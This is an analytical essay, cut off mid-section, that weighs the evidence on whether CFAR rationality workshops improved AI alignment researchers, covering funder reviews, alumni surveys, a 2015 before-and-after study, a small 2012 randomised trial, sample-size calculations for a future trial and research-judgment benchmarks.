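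The 38 alumni show how well CFAR's workshops reached the field, but not how the workshops affected it. In the example above, the workshop had no effect and only 14% of the population attended, yet 22 of the 58 people who became researchers (38%) had attended. Some of the real 38 may also have attended after starting their jobs.

The figure of 15 is more useful because somebody had considered each case. But a "non-trivial" role is a weaker standard than the "significant" role that CFAR required in 2017, and the wording can matter a lot. In August 2019, only about half of the AIRCS alumni with new AI safety jobs had credited the workshops with a substantial role. By December, CFAR counted 12 graduates who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and judged that the workshops had played a non-trivial role for nine of them. Three of the 12 had already left those positions.

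CFAR had also become more openly doubtful about its estimates. In 2017 it had been more confident about the size of its own role than about how much good each person would do. Now it wrote that even in the clearest cases it was hard to estimate what would have happened without CFAR, and that neither staff nor participants were very good at estimating this. It hoped to hire someone to help collect and analyse data, and it was setting up an outside board to publish reviews of its progress.

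The report includes a guess that about half of CFAR's impact came from things other than career changes, such as better reasoning about existential risk and useful friendships. This half includes any improvement in how well researchers think, but the evidence for it was harder to show to others. The report also says that the career changes disproportionately benefited MIRI, and that anyone who thinks MIRI's work has little value should lower their estimate of CFAR's impact.

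## What funders found when they asked

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants, totalling $2.41 million, mainly for CFAR's workshops and general costs. It supported SPARC, a summer programme for teenagers that CFAR helped to run, through separate grants. A foundation has more reason than CFAR's own staff to look for signs that a programme is weak, because it could fund a better one instead. But a foundation also focuses on the questions that matter to a donor, and Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether people were changing careers.

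The first grant was $1,035,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy supported the workshops mainly because it believed they introduced people to effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it. It hoped that some participants would then change their plans and work on problems such as AI risk. For this purpose, it didn't matter whether participants changed their minds because of the techniques or because of the people they met.

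About 70% of the money was for improving CFAR as an organisation, for example by raising salaries and hiring an operations manager. The foundation thought CFAR's management fell short of what it normally expected, and had seen only limited improvement in two years. It gave three examples of what the workshops had plausibly achieved, none of them about better alignment research: helping to bring about the Future of Life Institute, finding researchers for MIRI through the 2015 summer programme, and influencing the founder of Wave, a company that makes it cheaper to send money abroad.

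By the time Open Philanthropy published its reasons, it had finished evaluating MIRI and substantially lowered its estimate of the value of recruiting for MIRI. The next year it gave MIRI much more money, partly because of a favourable review of logical induction. CFAR had recruited the same people throughout, so Open Philanthropy's estimate of the value of that recruiting changed with its opinion of MIRI.

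### A test without a published result

One of CFAR's milestones under the first grant was to publish figures on its impact, especially on alumni who had significantly changed their plans. That may be one reason its 2017 survey was better at finding new entrants than at finding researchers who had improved. Open Philanthropy also planned to ask whether groups working on AI risk had hired anyone, or found any donors, through CFAR's influence. This was a good question because employers, rather than grateful alumni, would answer it.

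According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)*, CFAR largely met its milestones for organisational improvement. The foundation gave it another $1,000,000 over two years. It said it would judge the result mainly by whether CFAR provided "adequate evidence" that its programmes had improved people's career trajectories, but it didn't define "adequate".

In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $375,000, enough for about a year, and called it an "exit grant". It did not say whether CFAR had passed the test or why the support was ending. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2020)* (2020) dates the award to February, four months before CFAR announced its sabbatical, so the sabbatical can't explain the decision. Open Philanthropy also kept some confidence in CFAR, since it recommended another $700,000 for SPARC in 2022.

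The funder's exit is weak evidence against the workshops. A funder convinced that CFAR was changing careers cheaply would have had good reason to stay, but this one might have left because it found something better to fund, or because it believed the workshops worked but cost too much.

### A fund manager's reasons

The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for reducing catastrophic risks, gave CFAR $150,000 in spring 2019. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, justified the grant in the fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report by saying that CFAR had recruited people, made some participants much better at their work, and spread good habits of discussion through the communities around it.

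The second reason is a direct claim about capability. Habryka said that many of the people who improved were already working on existential risk. He gave no figures and named no one, so the claim is about as strong as any well-informed colleague's testimony.

Habryka's example of a good habit was double crux, which he thought had improved how people evaluated ideas and decided which projects to support. If he was right, even a study that assigned workshop places by lottery would understate CFAR's effect, because the people turned away would learn double crux from colleagues who got in, narrowing the difference between the two groups.

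He was less hopeful about CFAR's future because its founding staff and many other early employees had left or stepped back, and he thought their successors cared more about productivity than about finding out what was true. He was keener on AIRCS, the workshops for programmers, because they could concentrate almost entirely on forming accurate beliefs, though he expected MIRI to pay for those anyway. The grant was partly meant to keep CFAR from having to let staff go, which it might have had to do after skipping its autumn fundraiser. It had skipped the fundraiser because it thought it had made serious mistakes over a decision by a community dispute panel.

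The same round of grants included $30,000 for Alex Turner, the doctoral student who had switched to AI safety after a CFAR workshop. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report, Habryka praised Turner for reviewing mathematics textbooks in public, attacking open problems early and asking for criticism. But he thought Turner's chosen problem, measuring and limiting an AI system's impact on its surroundings, was very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core of alignment. He recommended the grant because other researchers he trusted disagreed with him about the problem. So even though Habryka could see that Turner worked well, he had to rely on other people's opinions about whether Turner was working on the right problem. Habryka didn't attribute Turner's habits to CFAR, and Turner had mostly credited Yudkowsky's essays.

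### The second request

When CFAR applied to the fund again that summer, it reported that 27% of attendees at a 2019 Future of Life Institute conference on beneficial AI had attended a CFAR workshop. It also listed 24 graduates who had later decided to work on AI safety, with confidential estimates of how much difference CFAR had made to each. Sixteen of the 24 were at MIRI. The fund recommended another $150,000, which a private donor paid instead.

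Habryka had hoped to reach a more confident opinion of CFAR by this round, but he still felt confused about its long-term plans. To explain why, he compared CFAR with a charity that hands out malaria bednets, which can report how many it has handed out so that a donor can work out roughly what they achieved. CFAR did whatever its staff thought best and deliberately avoided committing to simple measures of success. Habryka saw some merit in this, because organisations that chase a number tend to get better at producing that number, but it meant he had to judge the staff rather than the results.

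He did trust them. He had learned a lot from Anna Salamon about long-term thinking, and he had made many of what he considered his most important strategic decisions at CFAR events or with their help. He warned that this probably wouldn't convince anyone else. He also ran LessWrong, which received operational support from CFAR, so he was technically a CFAR employee, and he worked in the same building. The fund's second look at CFAR therefore relied largely on one more testimonial, from someone who had benefited from CFAR and had unusually close ties to it.

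Habryka was stricter about a productivity coach who applied in the same round with about 60 testimonials. He gave them little weight because none contained anything negative, and he thought a fair sample of clients would have included at least a few complaints. He preferred the approach of another applicant, who had asked people to write to the fund anonymously. CFAR's published case studies would do badly by this standard.

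### Asking 217 people what had helped them

In the autumn of 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who mostly did longtermist work, which aims to protect or improve the far future, or were interested in doing it. Rose, who describes the survey in *Introduction & Takeaways*, designed it with Claire Zabel, who had investigated the exit grant.

Open Philanthropy asked well-connected people in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend others whose careers looked especially valuable. It suggested that these advisers name people they would keep in the field even if it meant giving up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation. Of the 242 people invited to take the survey, 217 responded, a very high rate for a questionnaire that took about three hours, though each respondent received $200. Only some of them worked on alignment. CFAR's leaders, like those of several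 other organisations in the survey, had commented on its design.

Respondents first listed whatever in their lives had most increased the good they could expect to do, compared with classmates or siblings of similar ability. Each then chose the four most important items, which could be anything from a medical degree to a parent. After they had chosen, Open Philanthropy showed them a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places connected with effective altruism or the rationality community, and asked how much each had helped or hindered them.

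The foundation converted these ratings into "impact points". "Slightly helped" counted as 1 point, "helped" as 3 and "helped me a lot" as 10, and the corresponding ratings for hindering had the same values but negative. Respondents could give the top rating to at most three of the 34 influences. If someone ticked two boxes for one influence, the foundation averaged them, so "slightly hindered" and "helped" came to (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point.

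In the weighted version, each person's points also counted in proportion to a guess at the value of that person's career. The score for influence j was

share of j = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢⱼ / Σₖ Σᵢ wᵢrᵢₖ

where rᵢⱼ is respondent i's rating of influence j in points, wᵢ is that respondent's weight, and the bottom line adds up the points for every influence. One person with a weight of 100 who was helped a lot adds 1,000 to the top line. Ten people with weights of 10 who were each "helped" add only 300 between them. This is how OpenAI came to do much better in the weighted results than in the unweighted ones. Its employees tended to have high weights, and they tended to say that their employer had increased their impact.

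### Where CFAR came

Open Philanthropy published only the ten best scores on each measure and sorted the strongest influences into two tiers. CFAR was in the second tier, with OpenAI and LessWrong, meaning it ranked near the top on some measures and much lower on others. Open Philanthropy credited both CFAR's mainline workshops and its support for AIRCS and the AI Summer Fellows Program.

CFAR did well on the question about the four most important factors in a person's life. When all respondents were counted equally, it came fourth, just behind the Centre for Effective Altruism and just ahead of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. But fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named it. Most answers were things like a friend or an altruistic temperament, so a handful of mentions was enough to rank high, and two or three different answers could have changed the order. Open Philanthropy considered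 the weighted results more informative, and their order was fairly different.

Still, CFAR's ranking is more believable because it comes from answers respondents gave before they saw any list. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents were shown its name, and 13th or 15th when they weren't. But respondents knew that a major funder would read their answers with their names attached, and some may have answered the easier question of whether they liked an organisation.

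CFAR's score is least informative for the programmes most relevant to alignment research. When somebody listed AIRCS or the summer fellows programmes, Open Philanthropy split the credit equally between CFAR and MIRI, as Salamon had recommended. If one mathematician lists the summer programme because of three days spent on a problem with a MIRI researcher, and another lists it because a class on Focusing changed how they work, CFAR gets half the credit for each. The split is a reasonable way to divide credit between two organisations, but nobody can tell from it whether the rationality classes added anything to the technical material.

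Respondents felt negatively about organisations and writings associated with the rationality community more often than about others, and more often said these had hindered them. Rose noted exceptions but did not name them, so CFAR may be one of them. Some of the items respondents complained about also had a fairly large net benefit.

### The people nobody invited

Rose acknowledged that the survey mainly collected data about success stories. Such data can show which influences successful people remember, but it reveals little about how often the same influences did not lead to success. Suppose 15 respondents name a programme that has had 150 participants, and 15 name another that has had 1,500. The two programmes get the same score, although one in ten participants in the first became a success story and only one in a hundred in the second. Open Philanthropy did not adjust its tiers for programme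 size or cost.

A high rate of workshop attendance among successful people would prove little by itself. If 30% of them had been to a CFAR workshop, the foundation would still need to know the rate among equally able people who considered the same work but never ended up doing it. If that rate was also 30%, attendance was unrelated to success. If it was 10%, attendees had nearly four times the odds of success, (0.3/0.7)/(0.1/0.9), but some or all of that gap might exist because people already more likely to succeed were more likely to attend.

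Harm is even harder to detect, as it was in CFAR's case studies. Anyone whom a workshop had put off AI safety would not have been invited to take the survey, and the excellent response rate can't make up for that. CFAR's own survey has the opposite gap, since it left out everyone who hadn't attended a workshop. Both surveys missed people who had neither attended a workshop nor entered the field, so they can't show how much more common success was among attendees.

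The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran a similar survey in 2023. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% of respondents listed a programme or organisation that the foundation's team was funding among their top four influences. University groups were named by 25%, 80,000 Hours by 20% and effective altruism conferences by 12%. In 2020, at most 7% had named CFAR in answer to much the same question. University groups reach far more people than CFAR workshops do, so these figures don't show that a workshop is less useful than a university group to the person who attends it.

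In 2020, respondents were also rating their impact, not their skill at research. An alignment researcher who met a future employer at a workshop and one who learned there to notice weak arguments could both truthfully choose "helped me a lot", which would have given CFAR ten points each time.

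## Measurements before and after workshops

People who look back on a workshop may misremember what they were like before it. CFAR avoided this problem for workshops between February 2014 and April 2015 by questioning participants before they arrived. *2015 Longitudinal Study* compares their answers with the ones they gave to the same questions about a year later. Dan Keys, who wrote the study, was a research associate at CFAR, so CFAR was again assessing itself, but Keys published the disappointing results along with the encouraging ones.

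About a week before their workshop, 196people filled in the first survey, and 135 of them (69%) filled in the second an average of 361 days later, with gaps ranging from 190 to 564 days. The participants' average age was 27. Keys did not report separate results for researchers. Jessica Taylor attended a workshop in January 2015, so the sample may include at least one future MIRI researcher, but one person barely affects an average across 135 people.

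The study had no control group. Keys explained that assigning places by lottery would have meant finding people who wanted to come and then keeping some of them away for a year, and that not using a lottery allowed a much larger sample. A LessWrong commenter suggested instead comparing attendees with people who had wanted to attend but couldn't make the dates. CFAR replied that it would have had to search more widely to find enough people, for example by surveying LessWrong readers or applicants it had turned down. It had considered both options and decided against them.

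### What changed after a year

Keys reported each change as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations:

d = (average after − average before) / standard deviation before

The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. If d is 0.45, the average participant a year after the workshop would have ranked at about the 67th percentile of the same group before it. If d is 0.1, the average participant would have moved only from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

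The table lists all 24 effect sizes; positive numbers are improvements. The p-value is the chance of a change at least as large as the one measured, in either direction, if the true average change were zero. Keys called a result significant if p was below 0.05.

| Measure | d | p |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | below 0.001 |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | below 0.001 |
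| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | below 0.001 |
| Rate of finding useful techniques | 0.34 | below 0.001 |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | below 0.01 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | below 0.001 |
| Motivation while working | 0.24 | below 0.05 |
| Efficiency while working | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Happiness | 0.19 | below 0.01 |
| A logic puzzle | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | below 0.05 |
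| Belief in one's ability to solve problems | 0.16 | below 0.05 |
| Satisfaction with romantic life | 0.15 | below 0.05 |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | below 0.01 |
| Extraversion | 0.12 | below 0.01 |
| Satisfaction with social life | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Social support | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Agreeableness | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Belief that people can change | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Income | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Useful conversations | 0.02 | 0.85 |
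| Openness to experience | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Less perfectionism about others' expectations | −0.07 | 0.45 |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | 0.32 |

Thirteen of the 24 changes were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. So the participants changed, or at least their answers did.

For the measure with the largest gain, participants rated how regularly they planned a project's specific tasks, thought ahead about obstacles, looked up what others had done in similar projects, and got the project done. They improved significantly on all of these except looking up what others had done. Kahneman's textbook team learned by asking about similar projects, a year late, that they took at least seven years. For a researcher, the nearest equivalent is reading the literature before starting.

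Participants also reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before the workshop. They tried more of the techniques they heard about, and judged 39% of those they tried successful, up from 31%. The number of techniques they heard about did not increase.

The results for work were mixed. Participants said they felt like doing the task at hand for 63% of their working time, up from 56%. But they didn't work longer hours, and the rise in their efficiency, from 65% to 69% of what they thought they were capable of, could easily be chance. Their incomes didn't change significantly either, even when Keys left out students. But a year is a short time to expect a pay rise in, and income is a poor measure of success for alignment researchers, since someone who chooses MIRI over Google, as Taylor did, may well earn less.

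Psychologists conventionally call effects between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations small. In *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a later discussion on LessWrong, one commenter objected that if a four-day workshop made men taller by that much (about 0.8 to 2 inches), millions would join the waiting list. Another replied that the right comparison is with what other programmes achieve. The gain in conscientiousness looks large compared with the effect of ordinary ageing. According to research that Keys cites, conscientiousness rises by about 0.03 standard deviations a year at the participants' age, so they gained about eight years' worth in one year.

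The largest gains were on questions CFAR wrote itself, while scores on published psychological scales changed by no more than 0.24. CFAR's questions may have more closely matched what the workshops teach. They may also have made it easier for participants to give the answers the workshops had taught them to value.

### The missing evidence on reasoning

About a month after Keys posted these results, Salamon argued that poor reasoning held back AI safety more than a shortage of supporters. The study provides little evidence on that claim because most of its questions concerned well-being, personality and working habits. Keys wrote that it did not focus on participants' "epistemics", meaning how well they form beliefs, or on their impact on the world.

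The survey did test four kinds of reasoning: calibration; anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it; framing, in which the wording of a question changes people's preferences; and a logic puzzle. Keys worried that people would do better the second time because they had already seen the questions, so half of them got each question before the workshop and the other half got it afterwards. This meant that Keys could not compare each person with their earlier self. With about 60 people in each half, a study has a good chance of detecting an improvement only if d is at least 0.5, which is more than any gain in the table.

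Keys found no change in calibration, anchoring or framing. But the participants as a group hadn't shown a statistically significant bias on any of the three, so the test couldn't detect whether the workshop removed one. People who sign up for rationality workshops may have little of these biases, leaving CFAR little to fix, or the questions may not have been sensitive enough to detect them. Calibration is particularly hard to measure with a few questions. A perfectly calibrated person who is 80% sure of each of ten answers will get six or fewer right, or all ten, about 23% of the time, and will look overconfident or underconfident by luck.

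The logic puzzle gave a clearer result. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people say it's impossible to tell without knowing whether Anne is married. Before the workshop 34% got this right, and afterwards 43% did. With samples this small, the true change could be anything from about 8 percentage points worse to 26 better. Even before the workshop, participants did much better than people in the published study from which Keys took the puzzle, where 14% solved it.

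Salamon's argument was partly about people thinking together, and the survey questions closest to that were about conversations. After the workshop, participants were no more likely to recall a friend pointing out something they could improve, and they discussed strategies for being more effective no more often than before. The share who could recall a conversation in the past week about their own biases rose from 56% to 64%, but the increase might be due to chance.

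### What else could explain the gains

Participants rated themselves, and the better answer was usually obvious. Keys argued that some of the scales have independent support. For example, people's scores on the happiness scale correlate with how happy their friends say they are. Also, someone who exaggerates will tend to do so on both surveys, so the exaggerations should roughly cancel out.

Biases in self-ratings won't cancel out if the workshop changes which answer people consider desirable. Keys thought this had probably happened with planning for obstacles and with treating emotions as helpful, since CFAR recommends both, and advised readers to put less stock in those results. Both are near the top of the table. Planning for obstacles had the largest gain of the four project habits (0.48), and the emotions question came second overall. The workshop could also lower the ratings, because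 someone who learns what thorough planning involves may rate their own planning more harshly. Self-ratings can't show which effect was larger.

The share of participants in a romantic relationship, which is harder to misreport, rose from 58% to 67%. This seems to explain the whole gain in romantic satisfaction, because neither people with partners nor people without them were happier with their love lives than before. A workshop could help people find partners, but people in their twenties also find them without one.

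Dropout is less of a worry. If the 61 people who never answered the second survey hadn't changed, each effect would shrink to 69% of its reported size, so the gain in conscientiousness would be 0.17 instead of 0.24. The gain would disappear only if those people had become less conscientious by about half a standard deviation on average, which is hard to believe.

Keys made two further checks on whether dropout had inflated the results, using a combined score for the measures that had improved. The first tenth of people to reply had gained far more than the rest. Among the others, people who needed several reminders had gained nearly as much as those who replied sooner. If the missing people resembled the late repliers, the combined gain would fall only from 0.54 to 0.51. CFAR also pressed the missing people from the last two workshops to reply, which raised the response rate from 77% to 88%.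 The average gain at those workshops was again 0.54. This second check is limited because the extra effort brought in only about five people. Still, Keys was probably right that dropout inflated the results only modestly.

Three pieces of evidence count against another possible explanation, that participants would have improved over the year without a workshop. Keys pointed out that happiness, life satisfaction, emotional stability and extraversion don't rise on average during people's twenties. Older participants also didn't score noticeably higher overall than younger ones, which they would have if people like them improved steadily with age. And participants who answered the second survey after 15 months had gained no more than those who answered after six.

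These are good arguments against steady growth, but many participants were probably in the middle of a sudden change, since CFAR recommends its workshops to people in transition. Suppose a doctoral student who hates their project signs up for a workshop the same month they start looking for a new supervisor, finds one within six months, and is happier from then on. Their answers would look the same at six months and at 15, as they would if the workshop had worked.

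That student also illustrates regression to the mean, the tendency of anyone measured at an unusual moment to be closer to normal the next time. If people come to workshops when life is going badly, they will improve afterwards whatever CFAR does. Suppose they sign up half a standard deviation below their usual level and have recovered half of that by the first survey. Recovering the rest will then produce a gain of 0.25 standard deviations, about as large as the gain in conscientiousness. The improvement in how stuck people feel is especially doubtful, because that probably varies more from month to month than conscientiousness does.

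Keys noted that many people sign up months ahead, which gives them time to return to normal before the first survey. Keys also asked CFAR's staff, without telling them why, whether participants tend to arrive at a high point or a low point. On a scale from −10 (low) to 10 (high), the five who replied answered 3, −4, 3, −2 and 2, an average of 0.4. Keys concluded, with considerable uncertainty, that the results were probably about right or slightly too low.

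This is the weakest of the answers. The staff disagreed even about the direction, all five stressed that they were guessing, and they mostly met participants at the workshop, so they had little idea what those people were usually like. CFAR could have done much better by giving applicants the same survey when they applied and again just before they came. A rise in scores between the two would have shown that regression to the mean was already under way.

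A control group of people waiting for a workshop would have accounted for growth and regression, since its members would have experienced both. But as Keys pointed out, it would not have accounted for flattering answers, because people who hadn't attended wouldn't have learned which answers CFAR likes.

### The small trial of 2012

CFAR had already run a study with a control group. In the summer of 2012, it randomly chose 15 of 32 applicants to attend its early workshops and used the other 17 as controls. Both groups answered surveys before the workshops and about a year later, and CFAR asked their friends to fill in surveys about them. CFAR also interviewed applicants about intellectual topics and had the interviews scored for the quality of the applicants' reasoning. This was its most direct attempt to measure how well people think, but the scoring proved unreliable and took a lot of work,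 so CFAR didn't repeat the interviews a year later.

CFAR briefly reported the results in *Why CFAR?*, a December 2013 fundraising post. Attendees had become more emotionally stable (p = 0.002) and more confident that they could solve problems (p = 0.007). Their income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved. CFAR also reported "a much larger number of negative results" and promised the details soon.

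A trial with groups of 15 and 17 is likely to detect an effect only if it is about one standard deviation or larger, so the negative results don't show that the workshops failed. The positive results are also hard to trust, because CFAR asked many questions and a few could look impressive by luck. If there were 40 unrelated measures and the workshop did nothing, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.007 would be about 25%, though the chance that at least two would is only about 3%.

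Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find, because only a large difference can reach significance. If CFAR compared the two groups directly, a p-value of 0.007 implies that their confidence about solving problems differed by about one standard deviation. In the 2015 study, which used a different questionnaire for the same trait, the gain was 0.16 standard deviations. Keys treated the later study as an attempt to repeat the two findings. Both reappeared, which makes them less likely to be flukes, but the effects were much smaller and the study had no controls.

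A commenter on the fundraising post admired CFAR for running a trial at all, but thought it had reported the negative evidence and then ignored it. The commenter asked whether any result would lead CFAR to shut down, and thought it should at least have got people to exercise more, since that is the kind of habit it tries to teach. CFAR answered that it had never expected much from such a small trial, and had asked many questions to find out which ideas deserved a more careful test. That is a good use of a small trial if the careful test follows. CFAR said it would run another trial soon if it had the money, but its next large study had no control group.

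CFAR also does not seem to have published the full results of its randomised trial. In January 2015, a critic pointed out that CFAR still boasted on its website of "breaking new ground" with randomised trials, though it had published no paper on them. CFAR agreed that it should not be making that claim, said it was a bit embarrassed not to have written up the results, and expected to run another small trial that year. In December, a former member of the control group complained that CFAR had never reported their data, and said this made them trust the new study less. CFAR explained that it had thought the trial too small to be informative, admitted that not publishing it was a mistake, and again promised the numbers. CFAR does not seem to have run a second trial.

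CFAR also seems not to have published its survey of participants' friends. For the 2015 study, it asked two friends of each participant to describe the participant before the workshop and again a year later. Their answers would have been the best available check on self-flattery, since most of the friends hadn't spent four days learning what CFAR values. In December 2015, CFAR expected to post the results within a few weeks. When LessWrong users asked about its measurements several years later, CFAR referred them to the 2015 study and didn't mention the friends. The results may have been unremarkable, or nobody may have had time to analyse them. But an organisation is more likely to make time for results that favour it, so their absence counts slightly against the workshops.

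In that later discussion, CFAR said it was still collecting the same kinds of data and analysing a couple of years' worth. It now regarded standard psychological measures mainly as a "sanity check" on whether the workshops did anything. They were of little use for improving a class, because the results arrived months later, didn't distinguish the effects of individual classes, and were too noisy for comparing workshops. Based on the 2015 figures, if 17 of the 25 people at a workshop answered both surveys and the true gain in conscientiousness was 0.24, the measured gain would often fall anywhere between −0.06 and 0.54. To judge a class soon after a workshop, instructors had to rely on their impressions and on what participants said as they left.

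### Why alignment researchers have not been part of a trial

Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of CFAR's training on alignment researchers. The 2012 trial and the 2015 study both took people from general workshops. CFAR later ran programmes for people interested in AI, but it had good reasons not to assign places by lottery. It wanted to find recruits for MIRI, and a fair lottery would have turned away half of the best candidates. There were also very few researchers to include, and by 2019 more than half of those at the five organisations CFAR looked at had already been to a workshop.

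CFAR has also become less interested in this sort of proof. In its December 2025 fundraising post, CFAR listed being as data-driven as possible among the principles readers might wrongly assume it had. It said that it likes data, but that most of its material "hasn't been verified by RCTs" (randomised controlled trials) and that it also believes in acting on intuition. It now encourages participants to try many small experiments with their own habits and keep what seems to work.

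That is sensible advice for someone who wants to stop procrastinating, because they can tell within a few weeks whether a trigger-action plan has helped. It works less well for alignment research. A researcher who tries a new way of choosing problems may finish two projects in the next year, and if both go well, the reason could be the new method, a better collaborator or luck. One person can't repeat the year without the workshop, so somebody has to compare a group that attended with one that didn't.

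### How many researchers a trial would need

A useful trial would recruit alignment researchers who want to attend a workshop, including doctoral students and others early in their careers. Half, chosen at random, would attend immediately, and the other half could attend when the trial ended two years later. The organisers would announce their main measure in advance, so that they couldn't pick the most favourable of 24 measures afterwards. They would also count all participants in their assigned groups, including people who were offered an immediate place but didn't attend. Otherwise, the people who cared least about their research might drop out of one group and not the other.

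The number of people needed depends on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. If each group has n people, the measured difference between the averages will typically miss the true difference by about √(2/n) standard deviations. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times that, so d = 2.8 × √(2/n). Solving for n gives

n ≈ 16 / d²

for each group. The workshop numbers below assume 25 participants at each and count only the people who attend during the trial.

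| True effect (d) | People in each group | People in total | Workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 80 | 160 | 4 |
| 0.24 | 280 | 560 | 12 |
| 0.20 | 400 | 800 | 16 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 64 |

Before 2020, CFAR ran seven or eight workshops a year, so it could have provided the 80 places in about six months. Sixteen workshops would have taken about two years, and 64 is more than it ran between 2012 and 2020.

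The effect on research is likely to be smaller than 0.45, because that figure was for people's ratings of how they approached their projects, and a better approach would still have to lead to better results. Soares and Taylor estimated that CFAR had added between 5 and 20% to research at MIRI, which is a rough guide to the gain to expect. If the standard deviation of researchers' output is half the average, a 10% gain is an effect of 0.2 and a 20% gain is an effect of 0.4. But research output tends to be very uneven, with a few people producing much of what matters. If the standard deviation is as large as the average, a 10% gain is an effect of only 0.1, and the trial needs 3,200 people.

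A workshop could therefore be well worth attending and still have an effect too small for any feasible trial to detect. Five days is about 2% of a working year, so a researcher who became 2% more productive would make up the time within a year. If the standard deviation of productivity is half the average, that gain is an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, and detecting it would take 10,000 people in each group. A trial of 160 researchers that found no effect would rule out the more dramatic claims about CFAR but not the modest ones.

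The trial would need fewer people if the organisers also measured everyone's research before the lottery and adjusted for how good each person was to begin with. When earlier and later scores have a correlation of r, this multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, the trial would need about 200 people per group instead of 400. But if a third of the participants dropped out, as they did in 2015, it would have to start with about 600 in each group to end with 400. It would need still more if techniques such as double crux spread from the winners of the lottery to the losers.

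Comparing lottery winners with people on a waiting list would also not show which part of the workshop had helped, since winners would get both classes and four days with other alignment researchers, away from email. To separate these effects, a third group could attend a retreat of the same length in the same house, with time to work and talk but no classes in rationality techniques. If both retreats helped equally, researchers would not need to learn the techniques.

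### Measuring better research

The most natural measure is the quality of the participants' research. Each participant could submit their best piece of research from the two years, and experienced judges who didn't know who had attended could rate it. This would only work if the judges broadly agreed, and there is some evidence that they might not. To build a test called TASTE, researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by an AI model. At first, the raters' preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the raters discussed their scores and the team set aside the ones they were less confident about.

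Finished research may be easier to judge than proposals, but any disagreement between judges means the trial needs more people. If half of the variation in their scores is noise and only half reflects real differences in quality, the trial needs twice as many people as it would without the noise. Averaging the scores of several judges would help, but it would take more of their time.

A test of research judgment could give an answer sooner. *TasteVal* (2026), the benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn on which an AI model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, shows how one might work. Each person gets a research problem and a fixed amount of time and computing power. They choose which experiments to run and interpret the results, while an AI coding agent writes the programs. Because everyone has the same agent, programming skill gives little advantage, and the score mainly reflects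 the person's choices. The score is based on how well the solution performs, so it doesn't depend on self-ratings or a panel of judges.

CFAR's techniques ought to help on such a test if they help with research at all. Someone who has practised calibration should be less likely to use half the budget confirming a result they had good reason to expect. Someone who notices a vague discomfort about an experiment might stop it early. Participants in a trial could each take one problem before the workshop and a different one three months later, and the organisers would have results within the year.

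Jaffe and Sherburn designed their test to compare AI models with the best human performance, which isn't what a workshop trial needs to measure. They recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each problem, and used the best attempt as the human standard. That is a reasonable way to set a high bar, but two attempts per problem can't show how much one person's score would vary from day to day. If it varies a lot, the trial will need many more people or several problems per person. The experts also had directly relevant research experience and spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. At ten hours each, 160 participants would need 1,600 hours of reading for each round of testing.

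The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A trial could keep that rule to measure the person's own judgment, but researchers can now ask an AI model which experiment to run next. A workshop might improve people's unaided choices without improving what they do at work, where the model already makes up for their mistakes. Or it might make them better at noticing when the model is wrong. Testing participants both with and without AI would be worthwhile.

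*TasteVal* supplies the research problem, so it doesn't measure how well someone chooses one. *TastyBench*, a project to measure research judgment in AI models, distinguishes strategic taste, which includes picking a problem that matters, from tactical taste, which includes designing and interpreting experiments. *TasteVal* tests tactical taste. If a workshop persuaded someone to abandon a hopeless line of research, their *TasteVal* score would not reflect it.

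TASTE comes closer to measuring strategic judgment, since participants could say which proposal is better in each of its 92 pairs. Its creators estimate that researchers agree with the final labels 77% of the time. One person's score would be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, but the average of 80 people would be much more precise. In a LessWrong post about TASTE, one of its creators writes that nobody knows how well progress on one test without hard results to check against carries over to other such tests.

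A test like this has a worse problem for CFAR in particular, because the correct answer is whatever experienced safety researchers prefer, and participants could raise their scores just by learning to think as those researchers do. CFAR's workshops may have rewarded participants for thinking like their instructors. If the instructors shared the raters' opinions, participants could do very well on TASTE without improving their judgment. On *TasteVal*, agreeing with the instructors helps only if the instructors are right about which experiment to run.

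## Controlled experiments on calibration, debiasing and disagreement

Psychologists have randomly assigned thousands of people to training in skills like the ones CFAR teaches. Their experiments can show whether anyone can teach these skills in a few hours, and whether people who learn a skill on one kind of problem use it on another, but they can't show how well CFAR taught.

### Forecasting

From 2011 to 2015, the American intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored a tournament in which university teams competed to predict world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments on its volunteers. The team included Philip Tetlock, whose training for forecasters Salamon had cited as a reason to believe that thinking can be taught.

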